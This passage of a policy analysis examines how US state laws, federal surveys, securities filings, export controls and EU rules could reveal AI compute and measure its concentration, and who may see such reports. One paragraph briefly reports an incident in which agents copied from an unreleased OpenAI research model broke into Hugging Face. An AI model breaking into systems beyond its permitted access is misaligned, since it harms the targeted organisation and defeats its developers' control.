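SB 53 might also give California a partial inventory of computing infrastructure. It provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and to submit a report by 1 January 2027 that includes an analysis of the state's existing public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure. No other part of the law calls for a survey of hardware, and this part takes effect only if the Legislature funds it. Companies have no duty to answer the consortium's questions, and a survey limited to California would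 miss data centres in other states.

### How the states could add compute figures

New York could start collecting training compute figures without a new law. The disclosure statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and another section lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements that help safety and transparency. DIGIT could add a line asking for each frontier model's total training compute and how it was counted. This would be easy to justify, because the whole act depends on whether a model exceeds 10^26 operations, and officials cannot check that without the number. The daily penalty for uncorrected false information would then also apply to the compute figure.

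A question about all the chips a company holds would be harder to defend. The office would have to show that the question served the act's purpose, perhaps because a developer with many chips can run many copies of a risky model internally. Developers could reply that the Legislature listed the ownership and office details it wanted and left out hardware. Asking only about training compute would probably be a modest first step.

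California's yearly review of its definitions gives officials another reason to want the figures. The Department of Technology must consider whether the test is simple and whether a company can tell in advance if the law will cover it, and it must aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. The present definition does poorly on verification because outsiders cannot check a compute total that the developer keeps secret. The department could recommend publishing the totals or switching to a test that outsiders can already check, such as revenue alone. Switching tests would improve verification, but the public would know even less about compute.

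New York's office will report yearly from 2028 and may recommend changes to the act, though it has no specific duty to re-examine the compute threshold.

New York legislators may move sooner. A proposed second version of the RAISE Act would give regulators more power to examine how companies develop models, require audits by state-licensed auditors and possibly limit the computing that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Of these provisions, the limit would matter for measuring concentration because, as with the SAFE AI Act, enforcing it would require a reliable total of each company's computing.

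### Safety laws as a source of market data

Supporters of the state laws could fairly object to judging them as market surveys. Legislators wanted companies to disclose how they prevent disasters, and the California Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as a light-touch measure that uses transparency to make the most powerful models safer. A market survey needs common units and dates, and staff who can check the returns, none of which an emergency office would normally have. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency is the right first step because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Adding statistical questions to such a law might make companies oppose it more strongly. They could also object, with some justification, that training totals help rivals guess how they built a model.

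The objection is a persuasive defence of the statutes, and the lack of an HHI doesn't make SB 53 a failure. But the California Legislature's findings go beyond safety, declaring that greater transparency can advance "accountability, competition, and public trust". Competition is hard to assess without knowing how compute, the main input, is divided.

Reporting the total training compute for each model would also directly serve the safety purpose. A company must already estimate this figure to find out whether the law applies, so reporting it would take little extra work. Regulators could receive it in confidence, which would address most of the complaint about rivals. The supporters have the better argument on cluster capacity. These laws sensibly exclude cloud companies that train no models, and a state that wants to know how many chips those companies own should ask in a law written for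 that purpose.

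## Other compulsory filings that reveal or check compute

A cloud company that trains no models can stay outside the AI laws, but it still has to report to energy agencies, investors and export officials. These filings usually measure electricity or money, so anyone who wants a chip count has to convert the figures. Some have an advantage over the AI-specific reports because they come from a supplier, landlord or utility instead of the company whose compute is in question.

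### From megawatts to operations per second

An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the power for the server and cooling. Nvidia's standard eight-chip server draws up to 10.2 kW, or nearly 1.3 kW per chip, and cooling and electrical losses add roughly a tenth in an efficient data centre. A site with 100 megawatts (MW) can therefore run about 71,000 H100s. Their combined peak speed at 16-bit precision is about 7 × 10^19 operations per second, below the 10^20 threshold in the 2023 federal order.

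The chips in Nvidia's later GB200 racks use more power and perform far more operations. A rack of 72 draws up to about 130 kW, or 1.8 kW per chip, and cooling brings that to about 2 kW. Each chip peaks at about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second, slightly more than the B200 reaches in an ordinary server. The same 100 MW can therefore run 50,000 of these chips, which together reach 1.25 × 10^20 operations per second. An owner who replaced the old chips with these would cross the federal threshold without using more electricity.

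| Chip | Power per chip, with overheads | Chips on 100 MW | Peak operations per second, 16-bit | Power needed to reach 10^20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 0.9 kW | 111,000 | 3.5 × 10^19 | 290 MW |
| H100 (2022) | 1.4 kW | 71,000 | 7 × 10^19 | 140 MW |
| GB200 rack (2024) | 2 kW | 50,000 | 1.25 × 10^20 | 80 MW |

So an official who knew only a site's power could be wrong about its compute by a factor of 3.6 across these three generations, and perhaps by more if the site might contain Google's or Amazon's own chips. Asking companies for the model and number of chips, which they already keep in their asset records, would remove most of the doubt.

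The figures above also assume that the official knows the site's capacity, but many energy surveys ask for a year's consumption. Suppose a 100 MW site full of H100s opens on 1 October and runs at full power. By the end of December it has used about 221,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). That averages 25 MW over the whole year, so an analyst who converted the average into chips would estimate 18,000 instead of 71,000. Since the newest sites are often the largest, this error would undercount the chips in the clusters that matter most to a measure of concentration.

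### Energy surveys and the EU database

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, proposed a survey of data centres on 27 November 2026. It would cover every site with at least 1 MW of IT design capacity, meaning power for the computing equipment itself. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 respondents, each spending about nine hours a year on the form. The first round would run in 2027 and ask about 2026. Comments close on 26 January 2027.

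With a threshold that low, the form would cover practically every serious AI cluster in the country, regardless of owner or purpose. The EIA's notice does not list the questions and mentions only energy use and related physical and operational characteristics. The best clues to the contents are the three voluntary pilots that the agency started in March 2026 in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, DC, area. They covered server metrics as well as electricity and cooling. The EIA would have a better hardware census than BIS ever planned if the final form's server metrics included the number and model of AI chips, but the conversion problem would remain if they included only the number of servers.

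It is also unclear whether companies will have to answer. The notice does not say that filing would be mandatory, although Voltgrid News cites earlier press reports that the EIA was working toward a compulsory national survey. The agency would publish only aggregates, under a 2018 law that protects the confidentiality of answers to statistical surveys, so the public would learn how much electricity American data centres use but not who runs them.

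Even inside the agency, a site's operator may be the wrong company to count, because many data centres belong to landlords that supply the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. The landlord can report the site's electricity use but may not know which chips the tenants have installed. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the definition also covers campuses whose buildings share power and cooling. A developer's neighbouring halls would then appear in one record, at least where a single operator runs them.

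Utilities may soon report on the same sites. According to 商傳媒, a bill that Congress passed on 1 December would make the EIA add computing sites to Form 861, the annual report that electricity suppliers already file. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has also approved a register of customers that draw 50 MW or more from the large eastern US grid run by PJM. Utilities bill data centres for their electricity, so they don't have to rely on the operators' own figures for how much was used. Their records would be more useful for catching a false report than another form filled in by the operator.

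A bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Nanette Barragán would make more of the information public. Operators of any facility or connected group of facilities above 50 MW that houses equipment for training or running AI would report their environmental impacts each year to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency would post the reports online, leaving out confidential commercial information. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) notes that reporting was voluntary under a 2024 version of the bill.

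Reports on individual sites would be valuable, since an analyst could assign each site to an owner and add up each owner's total. But operators would probably argue that power use is confidential because competitors could work out their capacity from it, and the confidentiality exception might then cover the most useful figure. Enforcement also looks slow, because the agency would first ask an operator that hadn't reported to do so, and could impose a penalty only once the report was six months late. The bill sets no amount for the penalty and gives the agency no extra money for the work. Like the other pending bills, it will need to be reintroduced in January, when the Democrats take control of the House and Barragán's committee will have more reason to consider it.

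The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive already requires data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report each year to a European database. They report their installed power, energy and water use, floor area and some measures of server and storage capacity. The server measure relies on a benchmark designed for ordinary processors, so it is a poor guide to AI chips, and power is a better starting point for estimating AI compute. Officials hold the records for each site, but the public sees only national and EU totals.

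The Commission has since proposed further rules on disclosing energy and water efficiency, which entered a two-month scrutiny period, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*. Efficiency figures for individual sites would improve the conversion slightly by replacing the assumed tenth for cooling and losses with a measured value. They would not reveal a site's size, because a data centre with 500 chips can be as efficient as one with 50,000.

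The thresholds of these schemes differ greatly when converted to the same unit. The first two rows below count only the power for computing equipment, as the rules do.

| Scheme | Threshold | H100s at the threshold | GB200-rack chips at the threshold | What the public would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU database | 500 kW | 390 | 280 | National and EU totals |
| Proposed EIA survey | 1 MW | 780 | 560 | Aggregate statistics |
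| Beyer-Barragán bill | 50 MW | 36,000 | 25,000 | Site reports without confidential commercial information |
| 2023 federal order | 10^20 operations per second | 101,000 | 40,000 | Nothing |

Of these, the 50 MW threshold is probably the best for a study of concentration. A survey of sites with a few hundred chips includes many bank and hospital server rooms, so its total depends on how well the agency can tell them apart from AI data centres. The federal threshold would miss a company with many medium-sized sites.

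### Securities filings

Listed companies in the United States must publish audited accounts, and investors can sue them over misleading statements. Securities filings are therefore some of the most reliable documents available about AI infrastructure, and anyone can read them for free. Their figures are in dollars, however, so they are only an indirect measure of compute.

Three kinds of disclosure bear on compute. Companies report their spending on property and equipment, which for the big cloud firms now consists largely of data centres and chips. They must also describe the material cash needs from contracts they have already signed. Suppliers report the revenue they expect from contracts they have not yet fulfilled. In January 2026, for instance, Microsoft reported $625 billion of such revenue from commercial customers, about 45% of it from OpenAI. Microsoft's accounts therefore showed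 roughly $280 billion of future purchases by OpenAI, a private company.

Anthropic has also filed an S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, and amended it in November 2026. The form requires a company to explain its known contractual commitments and attach its material contracts, though the company may black out terms that are not material and that it keeps private. For a laboratory that rents nearly all its hardware, these commitments are largely to buy compute. The attached contracts can be more informative than the total commitments because they may specify megawatts or a delivery schedule, but those are also the terms a company most wants to black out.

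A commitment in dollars gives only a loose idea of capacity, because the headline figure doesn't have to include the price of computing or the schedule for using it. In November 2025, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. At $2 per H100-hour, that pays for 15 billion hours. If Anthropic used them evenly over three years, it would have about 570,000 H100s running at any time. Spreading the spending over six years, or doubling the hourly price, would halve that number.

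Past spending is easier to use because the period is known. At the same $2, Anthropic's nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 would correspond to about 2.3 million H100s running continuously. At $3 it would be 1.5 million, so the estimate is reliable only to an order of magnitude. If prices stay roughly stable, though, dividing a company's spending in one quarter by its spending a year earlier gives a decent idea of how fast its compute has grown.

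Adding filings from different companies is riskier because it can count the same chips twice. For example, Microsoft's spending on a data centre and Anthropic's payments to rent it cover the same chips. An analyst has to use only one side of the contract, which means choosing between counting owners and counting users.

Chip vendors' accounts provide a limited measure of concentration. Under US accounting rules, a company must disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but need not name the customer. In the quarter that ended in July 2025, two direct customers provided 23% and 16% of Nvidia's revenue, which implies an HHI of at least 785 among its direct buyers. But direct buyers are often firms that assemble servers for someone else, so this figure is weak evidence of who ended up with the chips.

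### The Federal Trade Commission's study

Antitrust officials can demand the contracts themselves. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about their investments and partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand special reports even from companies it does not suspect of breaking the law. The FTC asked about the agreements and the reasons for them, rights to influence decisions, and competition for AI inputs.

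The staff report, published a year later in January 2025, covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic. The developers had to spend much of the money they received on the investor's cloud. In return, they got access to large amounts of compute, sometimes at a discount. The cloud companies also got some combination of revenue rights, consultation or control rights, and sensitive technical information. FTC staff worried that such deals could make it harder for other developers to get compute and for partners like OpenAI and Anthropic to switch clouds.

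The AI-specific laws would not have produced this information. A register of chips can show that Amazon owns a cluster and Anthropic uses it, but only the contract shows whether Anthropic could leave. But the report did not list each company's chips or give its share of computing capacity, and the law bars the FTC from publishing trade secrets and confidential commercial information. It was also a single study, and the contracts it described may now cover a small part of the compute the same companies use.

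The FTC could use the same power again to ask a narrower question, such as how many AI chips of each model a company owned, rented out and rented from others on a given day. Because both parties to a contract would answer, officials could compare the two accounts. Under federal paperwork rules, an agency needs clearance from the White House budget office to put identical questions to ten or more companies, so the FTC could question nine without it. Five of those could be the owners that Epoch AI credits with 71% of the world's AI compute, which would leave four places for Nvidia and the largest laboratories. This is probably the existing power best suited to measuring concentration in the United States, but the commissioners would have to choose to use it.

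### The chip rule of November 2026

BIS can also learn about large clusters through export controls. Its interim final rule of 19 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that will supply a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Until then, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, US export controls had not stopped data centres from renting such companies access to chips that the companies could not have imported. BIS had held since 2009 that cloud computing was not an export.

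"Significant" means a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at both 16 and 8 bits, because halving the bit length doubles the speed. If a chip's scores differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts. BIS could have avoided the ambiguity in its 2024 cluster threshold by using TPP there too.

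Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 760 H100s or 300 of the chips used in GB200 racks, less than 1% of the cluster the 2023 order would have made companies report. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total computing power of a single data centre or of "linked" ones, which share resources and balance work as a unified whole.

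The rule does require some reporting. It adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but waives it for companies with US headquarters "provided certain reporting requirements are met", according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The exporter, or whoever later passes the chips on, must file the report. So when an American cloud company builds in Malaysia, BIS will learn about its chips from whoever ships them. If each report gives the model, quantity and recipient, officials could add up American companies' purchases in all five countries.

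Licence applications are another source of information about compute. A data centre that was already supplying a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. To judge an application, BIS must learn something about the site and its customers. The information will be skewed, because sites that don't supply Chinese companies have no reason to apply, and commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops and social networks, are exempt.

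Older Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulations require exporters to file reports after shipping certain high-performance computers to a specified group of countries. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) set out rules to improve reporting on newer customers of the factories that make advanced chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes that quarterly reports apply to chip designers with "authorized" status, which is provisional and covers firms that BIS has not yet approved. Those reports could help officials notice a new source of AI chips that a count of Nvidia's sales would miss.

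Export data don't cover chips that an American company installs in the United States, where it keeps much of its hardware. They are therefore a fair supplement for foreign sites but nearly useless for working out how the domestic total is divided among companies.

### Checking a declared figure

Every compute report discussed so far starts with a company's own statement. Officials could compare that statement with several independent records, which are useful for different purposes.

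Electricity is the easiest to measure. Utilities already meter large customers accurately, and a site cannot run chips without power. If a company declares 20,000 H100s at a site that steadily draws 100 MW, those chips account for 28 MW, and an inspector would reasonably ask what is using the other 72 MW. It might be ordinary servers, so the discrepancy would justify a visit but would not prove that the company had lied.

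A training total is harder to check from electricity use. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 10^21 operations for each MWh the site consumes. A run of 10^26 operations therefore takes about 100,000 MWh on H100s, or about 56,000 MWh on the newer chips. If a site full of H100s used only 40,000 MWh all year, its owner can credibly say that no run of that size took place there, even allowing for 8-bit training at twice the speed. A site that used 300,000 MWh could have trained such a model or spent the whole year answering customers' questions, and its electricity use would not show which.

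Chip sales records can be used to check how much hardware a company owns. If vendors' records show that 500,000 chips went to a company and it declares 420,000, the other 80,000 need explaining. Some may be in warehouses, and others may have failed or gone to a new owner. Vendors keep good records of their first sale, but chips are harder to trace after that because they pass through resellers and server assemblers before reaching a data centre. The registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss would record each transfer, but no government runs one for all advanced chips.

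For a developer that rents its compute, the cloud provider's bills are probably the best evidence of how much it used. They show how many chips of each type the customer used and for how long, and the provider has a strong incentive to get them right. At 40% of the 16-bit peak, a bill for 30 million H100-hours limits what the customer did on that cloud to about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, so a declared run of 10^26 would need another explanation. The technology is mature, since clouds already measure usage in order to charge for it. But regulators have no general right to see the records, and the proposed federal reports on foreign customers would have supplied only a small part of them. Bills also don't cover the models Google trains on its own chips, because no outside supplier invoices it for the computing.

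A provider usually cannot tell from a bill whether its customer was training a model or serving one. Someone has to examine the developer's training logs, as an auditor in Illinois might. The logs can show how the developer counted each stage of training, but the developer writes them, so the auditor still needs the bill or the electricity record to confirm that the work happened at the claimed scale. The records also have to cover all of a company's sites, since compute spread over several sites may escape a threshold that applies to each cluster separately.

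The most ambitious proposals would put the measurement inside the chip. Of these, location checks are the closest to practical use. A trusted server sends a chip a signed challenge and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds can be at most about 500 kilometres away. This can often confirm which country the chip is in, but it never identifies the owner. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built monitoring software that can help locate its chips, so a basic version exists, though customers decide whether to install it.

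Directly measuring the computation that chips perform is further off. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they are processing. A developer would later give an inspector a record of its training run, and the inspector would rerun small parts to check whether the results matched the fingerprints. In principle this could verify the size of a training run without relying on the developer's honesty, but it would require tamper-resistant chips, inspectors with their own computing power, and a reliable list of where the chips are. No reporting law uses such a system, and chips already in service may lack the hardware protection it needs.

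## Who may see the reports

No regime described so far publishes how much compute a company has. Officials often don't ask for the figure, and where they do hold it, confidentiality law determines whether anyone else can see it. The same law also affects whether officials could measure concentration, because they would have to bring every company's figure together in one place.

### The federal survey

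BIS could not freely publish the figures it received from companies that answered its survey in January 2024. Section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act protects information that the president deems confidential or that the company asks the government to keep confidential. Officials may publish or disclose it only if the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense".

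Under that test, an official who wanted to publish the reports would have to give a reason related to defence, perhaps that the armed forces had become too dependent on one supplier. Arguing that citizens should know who controls AI computing would not be enough.

In practice, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes that decision on the president's behalf. Under the resulting rules, set out in the bureau's *Industrial Base Surveys*, BIS treats every survey answer as confidential, whether or not the company asks. Anyone who willfully discloses an answer faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The maximum penalty for willfully refusing to answer is the same.

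The same rules let BIS learn a great deal, but only if it asks. If it asks for details and a company sends only totals, the answer counts as noncompliant. A private non-disclosure agreement is no excuse, so a cloud company could not have cited such an agreement to avoid naming its largest tenants.

It is less clear which other agencies could read the answers. BIS said in the Federal Register (2015) that it carries out these studies at the request of other agencies and works with them to choose which companies to survey. The rules don't specify whether the requesting agency sees individual answers. Agencies evidently don't share all their information, since BIS reserves the right to ask companies for information that another agency has but BIS cannot get.

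A judge might see part of a filing if the government went to court to force a company to answer. A Freedom of Information Act request for the answers would almost certainly fail, because the Act exempts confidential commercial information. But section 705(d) restricts only what the government obtained through its own demand, so an antitrust plaintiff or a congressional committee could still subpoena the company's own records.

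Congress might not be able to get the survey answers from BIS, because section 705(d) contains no exception for Congress. Until 1992 the section had a paragraph that let Congress and its committees see confidential data from the Office of Price Stabilization, which controlled prices during the Korean War. Congress deleted the paragraph long after that office had closed, so the deletion is weak evidence that Congress meant to deny itself access. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Federal Trade Commission could give a congressional subcommittee business secrets that it could not make public. BIS could reply that section 705(d) forbids disclosing information as well as publishing it. A committee would have a decent case, but the administration could probably delay handing over the answers for a long time.

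### The European files

In Europe, developers notify the AI Office and provide more detailed documentation only on request. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. This includes trade secrets and other confidential business information, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* shows. The European Commission's *Recital 167* also lists national security and the integrity of legal proceedings as interests to protect. Article 78 applies to documentation on systemic-risk models too, according to EdLaw's *General-purpose AI models*.

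Article 78 also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data and to delete it once they no longer need it for the original purpose. This is a sensible protection against theft, but it could hinder research on concentration. If the AI Office deleted a 2026 training total after closing its file, nobody could use it in 2030 to see whether the leading companies had pulled ahead.

The Act provides for some sharing between authorities. A national regulator investigating a high-risk AI system can obtain relevant information about the underlying model through the AI Office, and must also protect it, as SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* explains. The European Commission's *Article 74* describes yearly reports from national regulators to the Commission and national competition authorities. But those reports come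 from the supervision of AI systems on the market, while the compute figures are in the AI Office's files on models. *Article 74* does not provide for sharing those figures with anyone who studies competition.

Citizens have a somewhat better legal argument in Europe than in the United States, because the EU test takes the public's interest in disclosure into account. Under a 2001 regulation on access to documents, anyone living in the EU can ask the Commission for a document it holds. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest. A researcher could argue that the public has an overriding interest in knowing who controls frontier AI, and could challenge a refusal in the EU's courts. Applicants seldom win on public interest grounds.

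The Article 52(6) list of systemic-risk models should be easier to obtain, since the Commission must publish it. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, but that duty probably affects mainly when it can list a model. A developer may have to notify the AI Office months before it announces a model, and publishing the name then would reveal the project to rivals. After release, the name and the developer are already public, so listing them probably reveals no secret. The Commission could therefore keep a model off the list only until its release.

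Officials have been more cautious than that. When journalists asked in September 2026 which model versions were available in the EU, the Commission declined to comment, according to Cornelißen. Customers can find this information on the companies' websites. Developers may also claim that information is secret when it is not, and Oxford Law Blogs (2025) identifies trade-secret claims as a difficulty in enforcing the Act.

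The AI Act gives independent researchers no right to these files. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to use data from the largest online platforms to study certain risks to society. The EU could copy that arrangement for compute records.

### State records laws

The three states make some documents public and keep others confidential. Anyone can read a developer's safety framework and transparency reports, except for parts redacted to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Incident reports and summaries of the risks from internal use go to a state office instead. California lets only staff with "a specific need to know" read the internal-use summaries, and New York has a similar rule.

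California and New York both exempt these confidential reports from their public-records laws, and California also exempts whistleblowers' reports. California's constitution requires the Legislature to justify any such limit on public access. At the end of SB 53, the Legislature wrote that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, but it did not cite business secrecy. If the state later collected each company's total number of chips, this justification would hardly apply. Legislators who wanted to keep the totals from the public would need a better one or would have to rely on the general exemptions in the records law.

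New York exempts incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests, but not the disclosure statement in which a large developer lists its owners. Even if the state publishes only the developers' names, someone could request the rest of the statement. The state's Freedom of Information Law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and commercial information whose release would substantially injure a company's competitive position, so a private laboratory might persuade the office to redact its investors' names.

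The gap would matter more if New York added a question about compute to the statement. The answer would be a public record by default, and the office would have to justify withholding it. The Defense Production Act keeps the figure secret unless an official justifies releasing it, so a company with a lot to hide would have good reason to prefer the federal form.

The Illinois act follows California's template, so it probably protects similar documents. The state's general freedom of information law also lets agencies withhold business information that a company supplied in confidence, if releasing it would cause competitive harm. From 2028, the independent auditor will often be the only outsider who reads a developer's training records.

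California and New York will each produce yearly reports with anonymised information about incidents. California's will go to the Governor and the Legislature from 2027. The New York State Senate specified that its state's reports will go, from 2028, to the governor, the majority and minority leaders of both chambers, and the senior members from each party on two technology committees. The New York report may include any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, unless it would compromise trade secrets or security. An office that collected compute figures could therefore at least describe the trend to legislators from both parties.

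The table lists what a member of the public can get from each regime. None of the entries includes a company's compute.

| Filing | First official reader | Others who may read it | What the public can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| US survey of 2024 | BIS | Unclear for other agencies and Congress | No company's answers |
| EU notification and model documentation | AI Office | National regulators in some cases, courts | Nothing, unless an access request succeeds |
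| EU list of systemic-risk models | AI Office | Everyone, once published | Names of models, probably with their developers |
| State safety frameworks and transparency reports | None needed | Everyone | The documents, with redactions |
| California incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | Anonymised yearly information |
| New York incident reports and internal-use summaries | Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies | Anonymised yearly information on incidents |
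| New York disclosure statements | Department of Financial Services | Anyone whose records request succeeds | List of developers, perhaps their owners |
| Illinois confidential reports | State emergency and homeland security agency | Probably other government bodies | Probably no individual reports |

### Sharing between states

The state warned about a model may not be the state where it does harm. Narayan, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, begins with the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model. The confidential summaries of internal use would cover such a model. Narayan proposes that New York pass safety reports to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The proposal needs no new legislation, and it is practical because New York's AI office is part of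 a financial regulator.

The platform could easily carry compute figures as well, since a dozen companies' totals would fit in a small spreadsheet. If each state asked for the total on the same date and in the same unit, officials could compare a company's filings and notice any discrepancies.

New York may send incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", but these documents don't have to contain compute figures. New York's office could probably share disclosure statements too, since nothing in the act makes them confidential. However, New York's exemption for shared reports applies under its own records law and cannot bind a California agency. California's exemption covers reports that companies submit to its own emergency office, and it isn't clear that a copy forwarded from New York would qualify. Companies would reasonably want that settled before New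 York sent their figures to another state.

New York could probably also send more to California than it could receive in return. California's officials may send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or "appropriate state agencies", which may well mean only California's agencies. That permission does not mention the internal-use summaries.

Even so, a shared file would have a political advantage over a federal one, although the public still would not see it. No single administration could suppress the numbers, because officials who answer to different governors, often from different parties, would all have them.

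### The reasons for secrecy

Companies and governments usually give four reasons for keeping reports confidential: protecting trade secrets, preventing the theft of model weights, keeping data centres physically secure, and encouraging honest reporting. These are serious reasons to protect a model's design or a building's security plan, but they apply less well to a company's total computing capacity.

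A rival that knows a model's training compute and number of parameters can work out roughly how much text the developer used. A developer that has found a better balance between model size and the amount of text would understandably want to hide it. The company's total number of chips reveals none of this, because it covers every model, experiment and customer at once.

A capacity total can still have commercial value. Outside estimates for a laboratory like Google DeepMind are so wide that competitors would learn something from the exact number, and a cloud provider might charge more if it knew that a customer was short of chips. But the value fades quickly, because if a company's capacity grows fourfold a year, last year's total is only a quarter of what it has now. OpenAI has also disclosed its capacity over several years, apparently without expecting this to ruin its business.

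To protect model weights, a company mainly needs to keep secret where the files are, who can open them and how it guards them. BIS proposed asking companies about that protection, and a leak of their answers could directly help a thief in a way that knowing a company has a million chips would not.

A site's address is harder to classify. Large data centres appear in planning documents and satellite photographs, so keeping the address secret often achieves little. Plans of the power supply, cooling and guard posts would be far more useful to a saboteur. A company's total capacity reveals neither the address nor these plans, although a company with only one site would in effect disclose that site's capacity.

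The argument about honesty is strongest for incidents. An engineer who expects the public to read a report may leave out an embarrassing test result that a regulator would want to see. A company has less room to leave things out when it counts installed chips, though it might choose a more flattering counting method if it expected publication. BIS's survey rules describe forecasts as speculative and meant for aggregate statistics, and a listed company might avoid an honest forecast if investors could later sue over it. That is a reason to keep planned clusters confidential while publishing existing ones.

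Another danger, which Sastry and colleagues raised, is that a regulator holding every company's numbers would attract spies. Secrecy cannot fully solve this, because the office still has to store the data. Publishing each company's total would remove one thing worth stealing, and officials could keep addresses and technical details in a separate system or not collect them at all.

### When only the executive knows

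Suppose BIS had finished its reporting rule and then discovered that one company held 60% of the country's large clusters. The president and a few officials would know, but senators voting on an AI licensing bill might not. A voter worried about concentrated power would be relying on outside estimates, which officials with the real figures could not lawfully correct in public without the required finding.

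The executive also has its own interests in what the reports contain. The Defense Production Act lets the president collect the information and require companies to put government defence orders ahead of other customers. Officials could use a register of clusters to decide where to direct such an order. The federal government also buys AI, runs some of the largest public supercomputers and has already made Anthropic suspend access to one model. If the president found that withholding one company's figures harmed national defence, officials could release those figures while keeping a rival's secret, because section 705(d) does not require them to treat companies alike.

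Hadshar's worry about extreme concentration is strongest where a president and the leading developer are working together to gain control. The official who received the compute reports might be involved, in which case the reports would help the people they should restrain.

Europe has a milder version of the problem. The Commission reads the confidential files and decides what to publish. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model, as its spokesman Thomas Regnier pointed out in September. But it has no army, and most of the frontier companies it supervises are American. The European Parliament can question the commissioners, and the courts can review their decisions. However, Parliament cannot easily judge whether the Commission has ignored a growing concentration if it has never seen the reported figures.

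Defenders of confidential reporting make the strong point that without it, the best-informed people are often in private companies. Nvidia knows a good deal about where its chips go, the large cloud companies know who rents theirs, and voters can't remove the people who run either. An antitrust official who has the figures can at least oppose a merger, and a safety official can ask why a company has suddenly tripled its capacity. A secret report is plainly better than none for catching a particular company in a breach. Government records may also outlast an administration, so a later one could use them.

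The reply is less convincing for questions about political power, because legislators or voters often have to provide the remedy. The arrangement is also fragile. The public still cannot tell whether BIS kept the answers to the 2024 survey, and a copy held by congressional committees would have made it much easier to find out.

BIS already works under a law with better safeguards. It holds confidential business information from chemical companies under the international treaty on chemical weapons, according to *Disclosure of confidential business information* (2024) in the Code of Federal Regulations. CustomsMobile, which reproduces the same rules, states that the US government must also disclose such information to the treaty's international inspectorate, the Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The 1998 law behind the rules also gives Congress access. Either the chair or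 the senior minority member of a relevant committee can request the information in writing, so the president's party cannot block every request.

Congress could add the same clause to a compute-reporting law. Members would have to keep individual companies' numbers confidential, which would make it hard to explain their votes to the public, but they could still notice if an administration had misdescribed the market or quietly stopped collecting the data. When Democrats take over the House in January 2027, their committee chairs could ask for the 2024 answers even without such a clause, and BIS's response would test how far section 705(d) reaches.

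Independent inspectors could check the numbers directly. Amodei's plan and the SAFE AI Act would put evaluators inside the laboratories, and the European AI Office has organised a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models. Government inspectors may not be independent of the executive, even if they are independent of the company. The Illinois auditors will be independent of the state, but the company will pay them. An inspectorate could avoid both problems if it had protected funding, a head whom no single official could dismiss, and the power to report directly to legislators from both parties. It would also need authority to count a company's chips, because an evaluator testing a model may never see how many other chips the company has.

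## Turning reports into a concentration figure

Filings describe training runs, clusters, electricity and money, and the same chips can appear in several of them. Before calculating anyone's share, even an analyst who can read every filing must choose one quantity to measure, assign it to whoever controls it, bring the figures to a common date, remove duplicates and find the total.

### An invented market

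In a hypothetical market, companies A, B, C and D own all the large clusters and report capacities of 40, 30, 20 and 10 units. One unit is 10^20 operations per second, the cluster threshold in the 2023 federal order, so total capacity equals that of about 10 million H100s at 16-bit precision. The largest owner has 40%, and the HHI is 3,000. A merger of C and D would raise the HHI by 400.

Company X owns no chips. It builds AI models on 25 units rented from A, 15 from B and all 20 of C's.

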